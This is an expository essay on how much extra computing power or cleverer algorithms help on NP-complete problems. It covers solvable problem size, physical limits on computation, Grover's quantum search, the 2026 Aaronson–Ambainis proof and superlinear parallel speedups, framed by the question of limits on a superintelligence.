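# Returns to Computation on NP-Complete Problems, and What Complexity Theory Says About a Superintelligence

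## What NP-complete problems are and how returns to computation are measured

NP-complete problems are a family of computational problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of them, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case. Many ordinary planning problems are NP-complete. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. Other examples are packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit and timetabling exams in as few slots as possible without a clash.

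How much more of an NP-complete problem can a machine solve if it becomes a thousand times faster, or if whoever designs its methods becomes much cleverer? The logician Kurt Gödel put a version of this question to John von Neumann in a letter of March 1956. He asked how far one can in general improve on exhaustive search, and remarked how wonderful it would be if a machine could find a proof of length n in a number of steps proportional to n or n² (Johnson, 2012, *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*). The question has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence, where an answer of "not much" would seem to limit even a superintelligence, an agent far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. The answer depends on what counts as "more", which requires some definitions.

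### Instances, running time and growth

An instance is one particular case of a problem, such as one map of cities. Its input size, n, is the length of its description in symbols, or a convenient stand-in such as the number of cities. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that handles instances of every size, and its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes. Counting steps instead of seconds makes running time independent of the hardware's speed. The hardware's design also matters little. Stephen Cook notes in *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem, that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can generally simulate more efficient designs while at most squaring or cubing the running time.

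An algorithm can take very different numbers of steps on two instances of the same size. Theorists usually measure the worst case, so T(n) is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any instance of size n. A single hard instance can make T(n) large, even if the algorithm solves every other instance of that size quickly.

The growth rate of T(n) matters most. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its running time; in Cook's version, there is a number k such that T(n) ≤ n^k + k for every n. Growth is superpolynomial if it is faster than every fixed power of n, and exponential if it is like that of c^n for some constant c greater than 1. Some functions, such as n^(log n), are superpolynomial but grow much more slowly than an exponential. At a billion steps per second, the running times compare as follows:

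| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 8 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| n^(log₂ n) | 2 microseconds | 0.4 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 5 hours |
| 2^n | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10 nobody would care which of the three algorithms they had.

Theorists use "polynomial" as an imperfect stand-in for "feasible". Cook points out that no computer could carry out an n^100-step program, even on an input of size 10, and that some polynomial-time algorithms for certain graph problems are useless because their constants are so huge. He defends the convention by arguing that when someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm for a natural problem, a usable one tends to exist as well, though this is a generalisation from experience rather than a theorem.

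### Checking an answer and finding one

The problem that theorists use most often as the representative of the whole family is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses. Each clause joins at most three literals with "or", a literal being a variable or its negation, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true at once. Here is an example of Cook's with the letters changed, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

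(w ∨ x ∨ y) ∧ (¬w ∨ x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (w ∨ ¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬w ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Suppose someone proposes setting w and x to true and y and z to false. The first and third clauses hold because w is true, the second because x is true, and the fourth because y is false. Checking this requires reading the formula only once, so the work grows only with the formula's length.

The obvious way to find such an assignment from scratch is to try every combination, of which four variables have 2⁴ = 16. This formula is easy because nine of the sixteen work, so a few guesses will hit one. But a formula on three variables that contains all eight possible three-literal clauses has no satisfying assignment, because each clause rules out a different one of the eight assignments. Exhaustive search has to try all eight to establish this. With n variables it may have to try 2^n, which is the bottom row of the table. Established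 methods improve on exhaustive search by bringing the base of the exponential below 2, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

For satisfiability, finding a solution is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. Given a fast procedure that decides whether a formula has a solution, one can set the first variable to true and check whether the formula still has one. If it doesn't, the variable is set to false instead. Repeating this for each of the n variables gives a complete solution after about n checks. This is why results about yes-or-no problems can also apply to search.

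### P, NP and NP-completeness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Checking whether two points in a network are connected and checking whether a whole number is a perfect square are both in P.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The certificate can be no longer than some fixed power of the input size. For 3-SAT, it is a satisfying assignment, and for the question "is this number composite?", it is a divisor. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses the certificate and then checks it. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem on its own can ignore the certificate. As Trakhtenbrot (1984) stresses in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force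 Search) Algorithms*, the definition puts no condition on "no" answers. The eight-clause formula above suggests why those might be harder to certify.

The travelling salesman problem has to be restated slightly to fit the definition of NP. Nobody knows a short certificate that a tour is the shortest possible, so the yes-or-no version sets a limit L and asks whether a tour of length at most L exists. A tour that short is the certificate. Strictly speaking, this is the version people mean when they call the problem NP-complete.

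A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. In the Hamiltonian circuit problem, we are given a network of n points with links between some of them, and must decide whether a closed route along the links visits every point exactly once. We can turn this into a travelling salesman problem by making each point a city, setting the distance between two cities to 1 if a link joins them and 2 otherwise, and asking whether there is a tour of length at most n. A tour of n cities has n legs, so it can be that short only if every leg is a link. A fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would therefore give us a fast algorithm for the Hamiltonian circuit problem too.

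If the conversion and the algorithm that solves the new instance both run in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure. A conversion that takes n^a steps produces an instance with at most about n^a symbols, and an algorithm that needs n^b steps on inputs of size n solves that instance in about n^(ab) steps. But a reduction can still increase the running time substantially. If it squares the size of the instance, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps on inputs of size n takes 2^(n²) steps on the converted instance.

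A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Three papers in the early 1970s established that such problems exist, which is not obvious, and that they are common.

Cook's appeared first, in 1971. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* takes any problem in NP, a machine that guesses and checks solutions to it, and an input, and constructs a logical formula that describes the machine's entire run. The variables record the symbol on each square of the machine's tape, the machine's internal state, and the position of its reading head at each step. The clauses require the head to be in exactly one place at a time, each step to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the run to end in acceptance. The formula can be satisfied exactly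 when the machine can accept the input, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the original problem. Cook stated the result for tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment, and used a looser notion of reduction than the one above, but his construction gives the modern theorem. He also extended it to the three-literal case, 3-SAT. He acknowledged that he had not proved a lower bound on how long any of these problems must take.

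In 1972, Richard Karp showed that many problems outside logic are NP-complete too. Starting from Cook's theorem, he built a chain of reductions to about twenty more problems, including Hamiltonian circuit, graph colouring and the knapsack problem. (Johnson counts 19 new ones, Cook 20 and other writers 21, presumably because they differ over which ones Cook had already covered.) Karp also gave P and NP their names. In his opening paragraph, he wrote that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that these problems will stay intractable permanently. The paragraph is reproduced in *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by researchers in the field.

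Leonid Levin, working in Moscow, reached much the same results independently in 1971 and published them in 1973. His two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, lists six search problems to which every other search problem of this type reduces, but gives no proofs. It also includes a second theorem, which got less attention but is directly relevant to how much a cleverer designer can gain. Levin claims that for any such search problem, we can already write down an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial term.

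Levin's algorithm searches over programs as well as answers. As Trakhtenbrot describes it, the algorithm checks candidate answers in order of the length in bits of the program that produces each one, plus the logarithm of that program's running time. If a program of l bits produces an answer in t steps, the algorithm therefore checks that answer after roughly 2^l × t steps. For any particular program, 2^l counts as a constant because it does not change as the instances grow, but for a program of only 100 bits it is about 10³⁰. The algorithm is guaranteed to match the growth rate of the best possible method, though only on instances that have a solution, and the size of the constant makes it hopeless in practice. Practical conclusions drawn from a growth rate therefore need caution, because a statement that holds "up to a constant factor" can leave out nearly everything a designer would care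 about.

None of the three papers settled whether NP-complete problems are hard. This is the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no, but Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) says that the field lacks even a viable approach to a proof.

### Two resources and three measures of return

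A solver can improve in two ways. It can get more computing power (a faster processor, more processors, or more time), which lets it run more steps. Or it can get a better algorithm, which changes T(n), the number of steps the job takes.

The second of these is the part of "intelligence" that complexity theory can describe. The theory doesn't explain how a designer finds an algorithm, and it doesn't have to, because a theorem about the difficulty of a problem covers every algorithm for it, including those nobody has thought of. An essay on AI risk by the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, emphasizes this point and argues that intractable problems would limit an artificial mind however clever it was. The reasoning is sound where somebody has proved a lower bound. Nobody has an accepted proof of a superpolynomial lower bound for NP-complete problems,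 so for them this limit is a widely believed conjecture.

A better algorithm need not search at all. When Karp drew up his list of NP-complete problems, he could not classify the problem of telling composite numbers from primes. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, which can establish that a number is composite without finding a divisor. Factoring, the problem of finding the divisor, still has no known polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer. Much of what people mean by intelligence also isn't captured by comparing algorithms for a fixed problem, such as noticing that the instances at hand are of an easy kind or that a different problem would serve just as well.

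Returns to computation are linear if k times the computation gives k times the result, sublinear if it gives less, and superlinear if it gives more. At least three things could count as the result.

One measure of returns is the time saved on a fixed instance. Making a single processor a thousand times faster gives an exactly linear return on any problem, so the 40-trillion-year search in the table would take 40 billion years. Adding processors doesn't always give a linear return. The speedup from p processors is the running time on one processor divided by the running time on p processors. It is linear if it equals p, sublinear if it is less than p, and superlinear if it is greater than p. The speedup is sublinear when processors wait for one another or repeat each other's work.

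Another measure is solvable size, the largest n for which the algorithm is guaranteed to finish every instance within a given budget of steps. A linear return would mean that a thousand times the budget handles instances a thousand times as large. With an algorithm that takes n² steps, it handles instances only about 32 times as large. With one that takes 2^n steps, it adds only ten variables, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, so a machine that could just handle 50 variables can now just handle 60. This return is severely sublinear, even though the same algorithm on the same machine gave a perfectly linear saving of time. A superlinear return in size is possible but rather artificial. It can appear when an algorithm has a large fixed number of set-up steps that a small budget barely covers.

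Both measures also work for the output of algorithm design, since a new algorithm can save time or solve larger problems. The input is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit of cleverness. "Twice as good a designer" has no meaning until someone specifies what to count, such as hours of research or the computation spent searching for the algorithm.

The remaining measure is the practical value of the answers, in money or whatever else the user wants. No theorem determines how this value grows with computation, because that depends on the use. A delivery firm whose routes are already within 2 per cent of the shortest can save at most 2 per cent of its mileage, however much computing it buys. Such cases may be common. In a new introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) observes that rule-of-thumb methods often come close to the optimum on hard problems,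 and calls their success a mystery. Faster computing can matter far more to an airline that must publish its crew schedule by five in the morning. If its program yields nothing until it finishes at noon, the answer is worthless, but a machine a few times faster would deliver it in time to have its full value.

Measures of the returns to computation can differ widely on the same problem, as codebreaking shows. Suppose a cipher has a 60-bit key, and an attacker with no better method than trying keys can try 2⁴⁰ of them before the message stops being useful. The chance of success is about one in a million. A machine a thousand times faster extends the longest key the attacker is sure to break from 40 bits to 50, still short of the 60 needed. But it also raises the chance of reading the message about a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand.

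## How much larger a problem more computing power can solve

A machine that is a thousand times faster can break a key ten bits longer, or solve a formula with ten more variables by exhaustive search. Both figures follow because the largest solvable size is the inverse function of running time.

### Solvable size as the inverse of running time

We find the largest problem size solvable in B steps by setting the running time T(n) equal to B, solving for n and rounding down.

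If an algorithm takes c^n steps, the largest n it can handle with a budget of B steps is log B / log c. Doubling the budget therefore adds log 2 / log c to n, however large the budget is. For an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, that is one variable. For one that takes 1.307^n, roughly the best proven guarantee for 3-SAT, it is about 2.6 variables. Doubling n requires squaring the budget, because log(B²) is 2 log B.

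If an algorithm takes n^k steps on a problem of size n, it can solve problems up to size B^(1/k) with a budget of B steps. Multiplying the budget by m multiplies that size by m^(1/k), so the size grows in proportion to the budget only if k = 1, which means the algorithm runs in linear time.

A processor that performs a billion steps a second needs about 32 years for 10¹⁸ steps. Ignoring constant factors, that budget and one a thousand times larger reach the following sizes:

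| Running time | 10¹⁸ steps | 10²¹ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | × 1,000 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | × 10 |
| n^(log₂ n) | 212 | 326 | × 1.5 |
| 1.307^n | 154 | 180 | + 26 |
| 2^n | 59 | 69 | + 10 |

If computing power doubled every two years, the largest problem solvable in a given time would grow by 26 per cent every two years for an algorithm that takes n³ steps, which is still exponential growth. For an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, it would grow by one variable every two years.

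If a running time T(n) is superpolynomial, as in the row for n^(log₂ n), solvable size eventually falls below every fixed root of the budget. For any power k, T(n) is by definition greater than n^k once n is large enough. If such an n is the largest size that a budget B covers, then B ≥ T(n) > n^k, so n is less than B^(1/k). Reaching that point may require an enormous budget. With n^(log₂ n), solvable size falls below the cube root once n passes 8, but below the hundredth root only once n passes 2¹⁰⁰, which takes a budget of 2^10,000 steps.

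A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out the top two rows for 3-SAT, but it would not put 3-SAT in the bottom two. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is also superpolynomial, yet it could solve instances with 3,575 variables in 10¹⁸ steps, and nobody has proved that 3-SAT has no such algorithm.

The difference between the rows matters for an argument in Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Growth rates leave out the constant-factor gains from careful programming and specialised chips, which can reach several orders of magnitude. The essay argues that if such gains let one agent solve instances twice or ten times as large as another's, the difference is not slight. Under n³, an eightfold gain is enough to double n. Under 2^n, a millionfold gain adds only about 20 variables, and going from 59 variables to 118 takes a gain of about 6 × 10¹⁷. The argument therefore works for polynomial running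 times and is weak for exponential ones, though the essay has several other objections that do not depend on it.

### Why size cannot keep outgrowing the budget

No algorithm for 3-SAT can do much better than the top row of the table, because it has to read the formula. Suppose a formula contains seven of the eight possible three-literal clauses on three variables, which together allow exactly one assignment of those variables. Each of its other clauses uses three new variables, so it is harmless and can always be satisfied. The formula has a solution, but replacing any harmless clause with the missing eighth clause would make it unsatisfiable. An algorithm that left a harmless clause unread could not tell the two formulas apart, and would get one of the formulas wrong. With n variables there are about n/3 harmless clauses, so the algorithm needs at least about n/3 steps. If n instead counts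 the symbols in the formula, reading them all takes at least n steps, so the solvable size can never exceed B.

Solvable size therefore cannot keep growing faster than the budget. Suppose an algorithm with a budget of B steps can solve inputs of B/1,000 symbols, and each doubling of the budget multiplies this size by 2.1. The ratio of size to budget then rises by 5 per cent with each doubling. After 142 doublings, the algorithm would be solving inputs with more symbols than it has steps to read them. The same contradiction arises for any fixed factor above 2, though it takes more doublings to reach when the factor is closer to 2.

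None of this depends on whether P equals NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would greatly improve on the bottom rows, but with a running time of n^k, the largest solvable problem size would still grow only as B^(1/k). In the best possible case, k = 1, it would grow in proportion to B.

Fixed setup work creates a small exception. If it takes up most of a budget, doubling that budget can much more than double the solvable size. Suppose an algorithm spends a million steps building a table and then takes n steps on an input of size n. A budget of 1,001,000 steps handles inputs of size 1,000. Doubling the budget leaves 1,002,000 steps after the table is built, so solvable size grows about a thousandfold. The next doubling roughly triples it, the one after that multiplies it by 2.3, and the factor keeps falling towards 2. An exponential algorithm can show the same effect. With a running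 time of 1,000,000 + 2^n, a budget of 1,000,002 steps handles one variable and twice that budget handles 19, after which progress soon slows to one variable per doubling.

### One instance and repeated trials

The return on a single instance differs from the return in solvable size because it is a step function. If an algorithm needs 6 × 10¹⁷ steps to solve a particular formula, a budget of 5 × 10¹⁷ produces no answer, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁷ produces the answer, and anything beyond that is wasted. Someone with the smaller budget would get the answer by adding 20 per cent more computing, but can't infer from this what the next 20 per cent will do.

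Returns to computing power are smoother across a large and varied collection of instances. Suppose a firm has a hundred formulas, one of each size from 1 to 100 variables, and a formula with n variables takes the full 2^n steps. Each doubling of the computing power available per formula then lets the firm settle one more. Returns depend on how difficulty varies across the collection, so an unusual collection, with many formulas that need slightly more computing power than the firm has, could give a burst of more than proportional returns.

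Many practical algorithms work by making repeated random attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, ten attempts give a 9.6 per cent chance of success, a hundred give 63 per cent, and two hundred give 87 per cent. The k-th attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance of success, which is less than the previous attempt added. The chance of success therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts while it is small, and more slowly as it rises.

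A systematic search such as the codebreaker's does slightly better. It never tries the same candidate twice, so its chance of success grows in exact proportion to the number of tries until the search is complete.

### How far the laws of physics allow brute force to go

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the largest number of operations that any computer could have performed since the big bang. A theorem by Margolus and Levitin limits how fast a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and therefore how many elementary operations it can perform per second. The limit is 2E/πħ, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe, multiplied by the universe's age, and arrived at a maximum of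 about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits.

With a budget of 10¹²⁰ steps, exhaustive search can solve problems with up to 398 variables, even if checking a candidate takes only one operation. Lloyd also made a deliberately high estimate of the operations performed by all computers built up to about 2001. His figure of roughly 2 × 10³¹ is enough for 103 variables. The budget for the whole history of the universe is about 10⁸⁹ times larger than the budget for those computers, but the solvable size is less than four times larger.

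Lloyd's estimate is rough. He ignores factors such as 2π, rounds the age of the universe to 10¹⁰ years, and warns that his treatment of gravity is provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. These approximations matter little here, because an error of a factor of a hundred would change the answer by fewer than seven variables. In his formula, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so waiting until the universe is twice as old would add only two more variables.

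The choice of algorithm matters far more at this scale. With the same budget, an algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps would solve formulas with 1,032 variables, and one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would solve formulas with about a million. The limit of 398 variables applies to exhaustive search in the worst case, and people routinely solve much larger formulas that are not worst cases.

*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) surveyed proposals for escaping the limit with physical processes that do something other than ordinary computation, ranging from soap bubbles and protein folding to time travel. Aaronson did not believe that any of them would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The survey also covered quantum computing, the proposal for which theorists can say most precisely how much exhaustive search would gain.

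### Quantum search

A quantum computer's state assigns a number called an amplitude to every possible string of bits. When someone measures the computer, the probability of seeing a particular string is the square of the size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as reinforce one another.

A quantum computer can evaluate a formula on all 2^n assignments at once, in a single combined state. But *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) points out that measuring this state straight away reveals the correct assignment with a probability of only 1/2^n, no better than a guess. The algorithm has to increase the amplitude of the correct assignment before the measurement.

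Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, found a way to do this. His algorithm searches N items for the one that passes a test. It starts by giving every item the same amplitude, 1/√N, and then repeats two operations. The first flips the sign of the amplitude of the item that passes. The second reflects every amplitude about their average, so that an amplitude below the average moves to the same distance above it.

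With four items, every amplitude starts at ½, and the first operation changes the correct item's to −½. The average is now ¼. Reflecting about it takes the correct item's amplitude from −½ to 1 and the other three from ½ to 0, so a measurement is certain to find the correct item after a single use of the test. When N is large, the first round roughly triples the correct item's amplitude, from 1/√N to 3/√N, and each later round adds about 2/√N until the amplitude is close to 1. The whole search takes about (π/4)√N rounds, whereas a classical search would examine N/2 items on average. Further rounds would make the amplitude fall again.

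A formula with n variables has N = 2^n assignments, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) rounds. Halving the exponent doubles the number of variables that exhaustive search can handle in a given number of steps. With 10¹⁸ rounds, Grover's algorithm can handle about 120 variables instead of 59, and a thousandfold increase adds 20 instead of 10. Even with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations, it could handle just under 800. Since 2^(n/2) is about 1.414^n, quantum exhaustive search is slower for large n than the classical algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps. Grover's method can also speed up cleverer algorithms that consist of repeated random attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, finding a success takes about 1/√p rounds instead of 1/p attempts, which at best doubles the problem size these algorithms can solve.

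With Grover's algorithm, the chance of success can grow more than proportionally with computation. Bennett and colleagues calculate that the chance after k quantum tries is about 4k²/2^n while it is small, so doubling the computation quadruples the chance. Against a 60-bit key, about a million tries have roughly a four in a million chance of success, and two million have a sixteen in a million chance. This continues until success is likely, after about 840 million tries. But each extra bit of key multiplies the work needed to make success likely by √2.

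No other quantum algorithm can improve on 2^(n/2) if it treats the problem as a black box, which tests candidates but reveals nothing about how it works. The proof compares two runs of the same quantum program, one with a box that returns "no" for every string and one with a box that returns "yes" for a single hidden string. The runs can diverge only through the part of each query that falls on the hidden string. A query's squared amplitudes add up to 1 across all 2^n strings, so the hidden string's share is on average 1/2^n, which corresponds to an amplitude of 1/2^(n/2). Each query can therefore move the two runs apart by only about 2/2^(n/2), so it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) queries before any measurement can reliably tell the final states apart.

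Bennett and colleagues use this to prove that if the procedure that checks certificates may consult a black box filled with random answers, then with probability 1 no quantum computer solves every problem in NP in time that grows more slowly than 2^(n/2). They emphasise that this does not rule out a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. An algorithm can read the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, unlike the contents of a black box, and might exploit what they contain. The theorem rules out reaching polynomial time through quantum mechanics alone, without using anything about the problem.

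Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, sharpened the result by proving that for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives the highest chance of success that quantum mechanics permits. He also showed that S quantum computers working together finish only √S times sooner than one, so a thousand would be about 32 times faster. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) examines the easier task of finding only which block of the list contains the item, and reports that a straightforward parallel search built on this task does no better than existing parallel versions of Grover's algorithm.

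### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Some quantum algorithms do far better than Grover's. Peter Shor's factors whole numbers in polynomial time by finding the period of a repeating sequence, and very few sequences repeat in this way. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in the late 2000s that a superpolynomial speedup always needs some special structure like this, at least for yes-or-no questions and when speed is measured only by how many bits of the input the algorithm looks at.

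They reduced the question to one about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability from flipping that bit in a random input. The conjecture is that a polynomial of degree d whose values lie between 0 and 1 must have a bit with substantial influence, unless the polynomial is almost constant. For example, each bit has little influence on the average of N bits, but that average also barely varies from one random input to the next.

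Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) proves that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where v is the polynomial's variance over random inputs and d is its degree. A classical algorithm can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and substituting its value into the polynomial, until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the quantum algorithm makes T queries, the classical one needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ to estimate its probability of answering "yes" to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of inputs. This bound is polynomial, but for T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1 it is about 7 × 10³⁴ queries.

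The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced the proof on 6 November 2026. Turturean discloses that AI models produced the mathematics in a run of the company's research system with a non-public Anthropic model. He chose the problem, built the system and edited the paper. Lean, a program that checks formalised proofs step by step, has accepted the theorem about polynomials. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms rests on Aaronson and Ambainis's 2014 paper. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reported that the work had not yet gone through standard independent peer review. On 8 November the Russian report *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026) said that academic review was under way and that people still had to confirm that the formal version matches the original conjecture.

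Specialists were quick to examine the proof. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood it but believed it, because of the Lean check and because other experts had gone through it. On 10 November, four of those experts published their own account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which proves a version with weaker exponents. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gave a second, different proof the same day. It takes one inequality from Turturean and proves the special case it needs from scratch, so a mistake elsewhere in his sixty pages would not affect its argument. A proof claimed in 2019 turned out to be wrong, but it had far less support. The result is very probably correct, although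 as of 10 November it had not completed formal peer review.

The theorem rules out a kind of quantum speedup that, according to Aaronson, most researchers already doubted. It does not affect Shor's algorithm, whose input is highly structured, or quantum simulations of physics and chemistry. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues note that the corresponding claim about search problems is false. Yamakawa and Zhandry have constructed a counterexample, a search problem on a random black box that a quantum algorithm can solve with polynomially many queries but a classical algorithm can solve only with exponentially many. Nobody has shown that this problem is NP-complete.

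The theorem changes nothing for exhaustive search, because it allows the classical algorithm to fail on a small fraction of inputs. For example, a classical algorithm asked whether a long list of random bits contains at least one 1 can answer "yes" without looking and will almost never be wrong. Grover's algorithm is useful for the extremely rare lists that contain a single 1 or none, and worst-case guarantees for 3-SAT have to cover the formulas that correspond to these lists.

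## When extra processors give a more than proportional speedup

Two processors sometimes finish a search more than twice as fast as one. Researchers have measured such superlinear speedups since the 1980s, and these measurements are the main evidence that returns to computing power on NP-complete problems can be more than proportional. The speedups usually occur because the single processor was searching in a bad order.

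### How the order of a search creates the speedup

Many algorithms for NP-complete problems search a tree of choices. For 3-SAT, each level of the tree fixes the value of one variable, and each leaf is a complete assignment. Suppose each half of the tree has N leaves, and the only solution is the first leaf of the right half. A single processor working from left to right checks all N leaves of the left half first, so it finds the solution at step N + 1. If two processors search one half each, one of them finds it at step 1. If N is a million, the speedup is 1,000,001. *Adaptive Parallel Iterative Deepening Search* (2011) uses the same arrangement to explain why parallel searches can beat a linear speedup.

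If the solution is the first leaf of the left half instead, adding the second processor saves no time. If the solution is equally likely to be any of the 2N leaves, one processor needs N + ½ steps on average and two need (N + 1)/2, so the ratio of the averages is slightly less than 2. If there is no solution, the search has to cover all 2N leaves, and two processors take exactly half as long as one. This is the worst case, and solvable size depends on the slowest instance, so a lucky split does not increase it.

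Vipin Kumar and V. Nageshwara Rao ran some of the best-known early experiments, using the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order in a four-by-four frame. In their program, one processor starts with the whole search tree, and any processor that runs out of work takes over some of another's unexplored branches. *Parallel depth first search. Part I. Implementation* reports fairly linear speedups on up to 30 processors of one machine and up to 128 of two others. In the companion paper, Kumar and Rao assumed that the search continues until it has found every solution, to keep lucky and unlucky splits of the tree out of the analysis.

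Speedup can be superlinear when the search stops at the first solution. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes Rao and Kumar's 1988 work on the 15-puzzle as probably the first report of superlinear speedup, but there was an earlier one. *Superlinear speedup for parallel backtracking* (1987), by Speckenmeyer, Monien and Vornberger, described a satisfiability program that ran on a ring of processors and achieved superlinear speedup on average, not just on selected formulas.

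Luck alone can't make the average speedup superlinear, and both groups attributed it to the way solutions cluster. Rao and Kumar (1993), in *On The Efficiency Of Parallel Backtracking*, showed with a mathematical model that simple backtracking has a linear average speedup if solutions are spread uniformly over the tree, and a superlinear one if they are not. Suppose each half of a tree has 1,000 leaves, and nine solutions are scattered at random in one half, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. Searching the correct half takes about 100 steps on average to find a solution, so two processors, one on each half, need about 100 steps. One processor working from left to right needs about 600, six times as many, because half the time it first searches all 1,000 leaves of the empty half.

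Clustering may not fully explain the speedups on satisfiability problems. In *On the Reasons for Average Superlinear Speedup in Parallel Backtrack Search*, Goerdt and Kamps (1993) accepted the observed speedups but argued that the clustering models have serious defects for satisfiability, and proposed a different model.

Splitting a search among processors can increase the total work as well as reduce it. *Search Algorithms for Discrete Optimization Problems*, a set of textbook slides by Grama, Gupta and colleagues, gives a small example of each. In the first, one processor generates 13 nodes of the tree before reaching the goal, while two processors generate only 9 between them. In the second, one processor generates 7 nodes and two generate 12. The speedup from p processors is at most p × W/Wₚ, where W is the work done by one processor and Wₚ is the total work done by all p. The limit is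 therefore about 2.9 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

Optimisation problems add another source of variation. Branch and bound, a method for solving them, records the best solution so far and skips any branch that cannot improve on it. If an extra processor finds a good solution early, all the processors can skip more of the tree. But a processor may also waste time on branches that a sequential search would have skipped. According to *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* (2017), a parallel search can take exponentially longer than a sequential one if it changes the search order badly, though certain rules about the order can guarantee that it won't.

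*The Shape of the Search Tree for the Maximum Clique Problem* (2014) examined these effects on the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Superlinear speedups were common, but only because the parallel program searched in an order that encouraged them. A sequential search makes its first choices, at the top of the tree, using a rule of thumb that tends to be least reliable there. Extra processors explored some of the alternatives, so a poor early choice delayed the search less.

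### One processor can take turns

A single processor can imitate p processors by doing the first step of each one's task, then the second step of each, and so on. If the p processors finish in Tₚ steps, the imitation finishes in at most p × Tₚ steps. The best one-processor method is at least as fast as this imitation, so p processors are at most p times as fast as that method. The bound is approximate on a real machine, because switching between tasks takes time.

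In the first example, a single processor that alternates between the two halves of the tree finds the solution at step 2 instead of step N + 1, so two processors are only twice as fast. In the example with nine clustered solutions, alternating takes about 200 steps on average instead of 600, which reduces the speedup from sixfold to twofold. The rest of the original speedup came from searching in a different order, which a single processor can also do.

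*Going Superlinear*, an article for programmers, considers the objection that the superlinear speedups in its examples only show that the sequential program was inefficient. The objection is correct about the number of steps. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) similarly describes one form of apparent superlinearity as an "artifact of choosing the wrong baseline".

The baseline can be wrong by a large factor. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) describes a maze-solving program that ran forty times faster on two threads, or parts of a program that can run at the same time. The threads obstructed each other, which greatly reduced the total amount of maze they searched. A single thread alternating between their work could therefore have run about twenty times faster than the original single-threaded program, ignoring the time spent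 switching.

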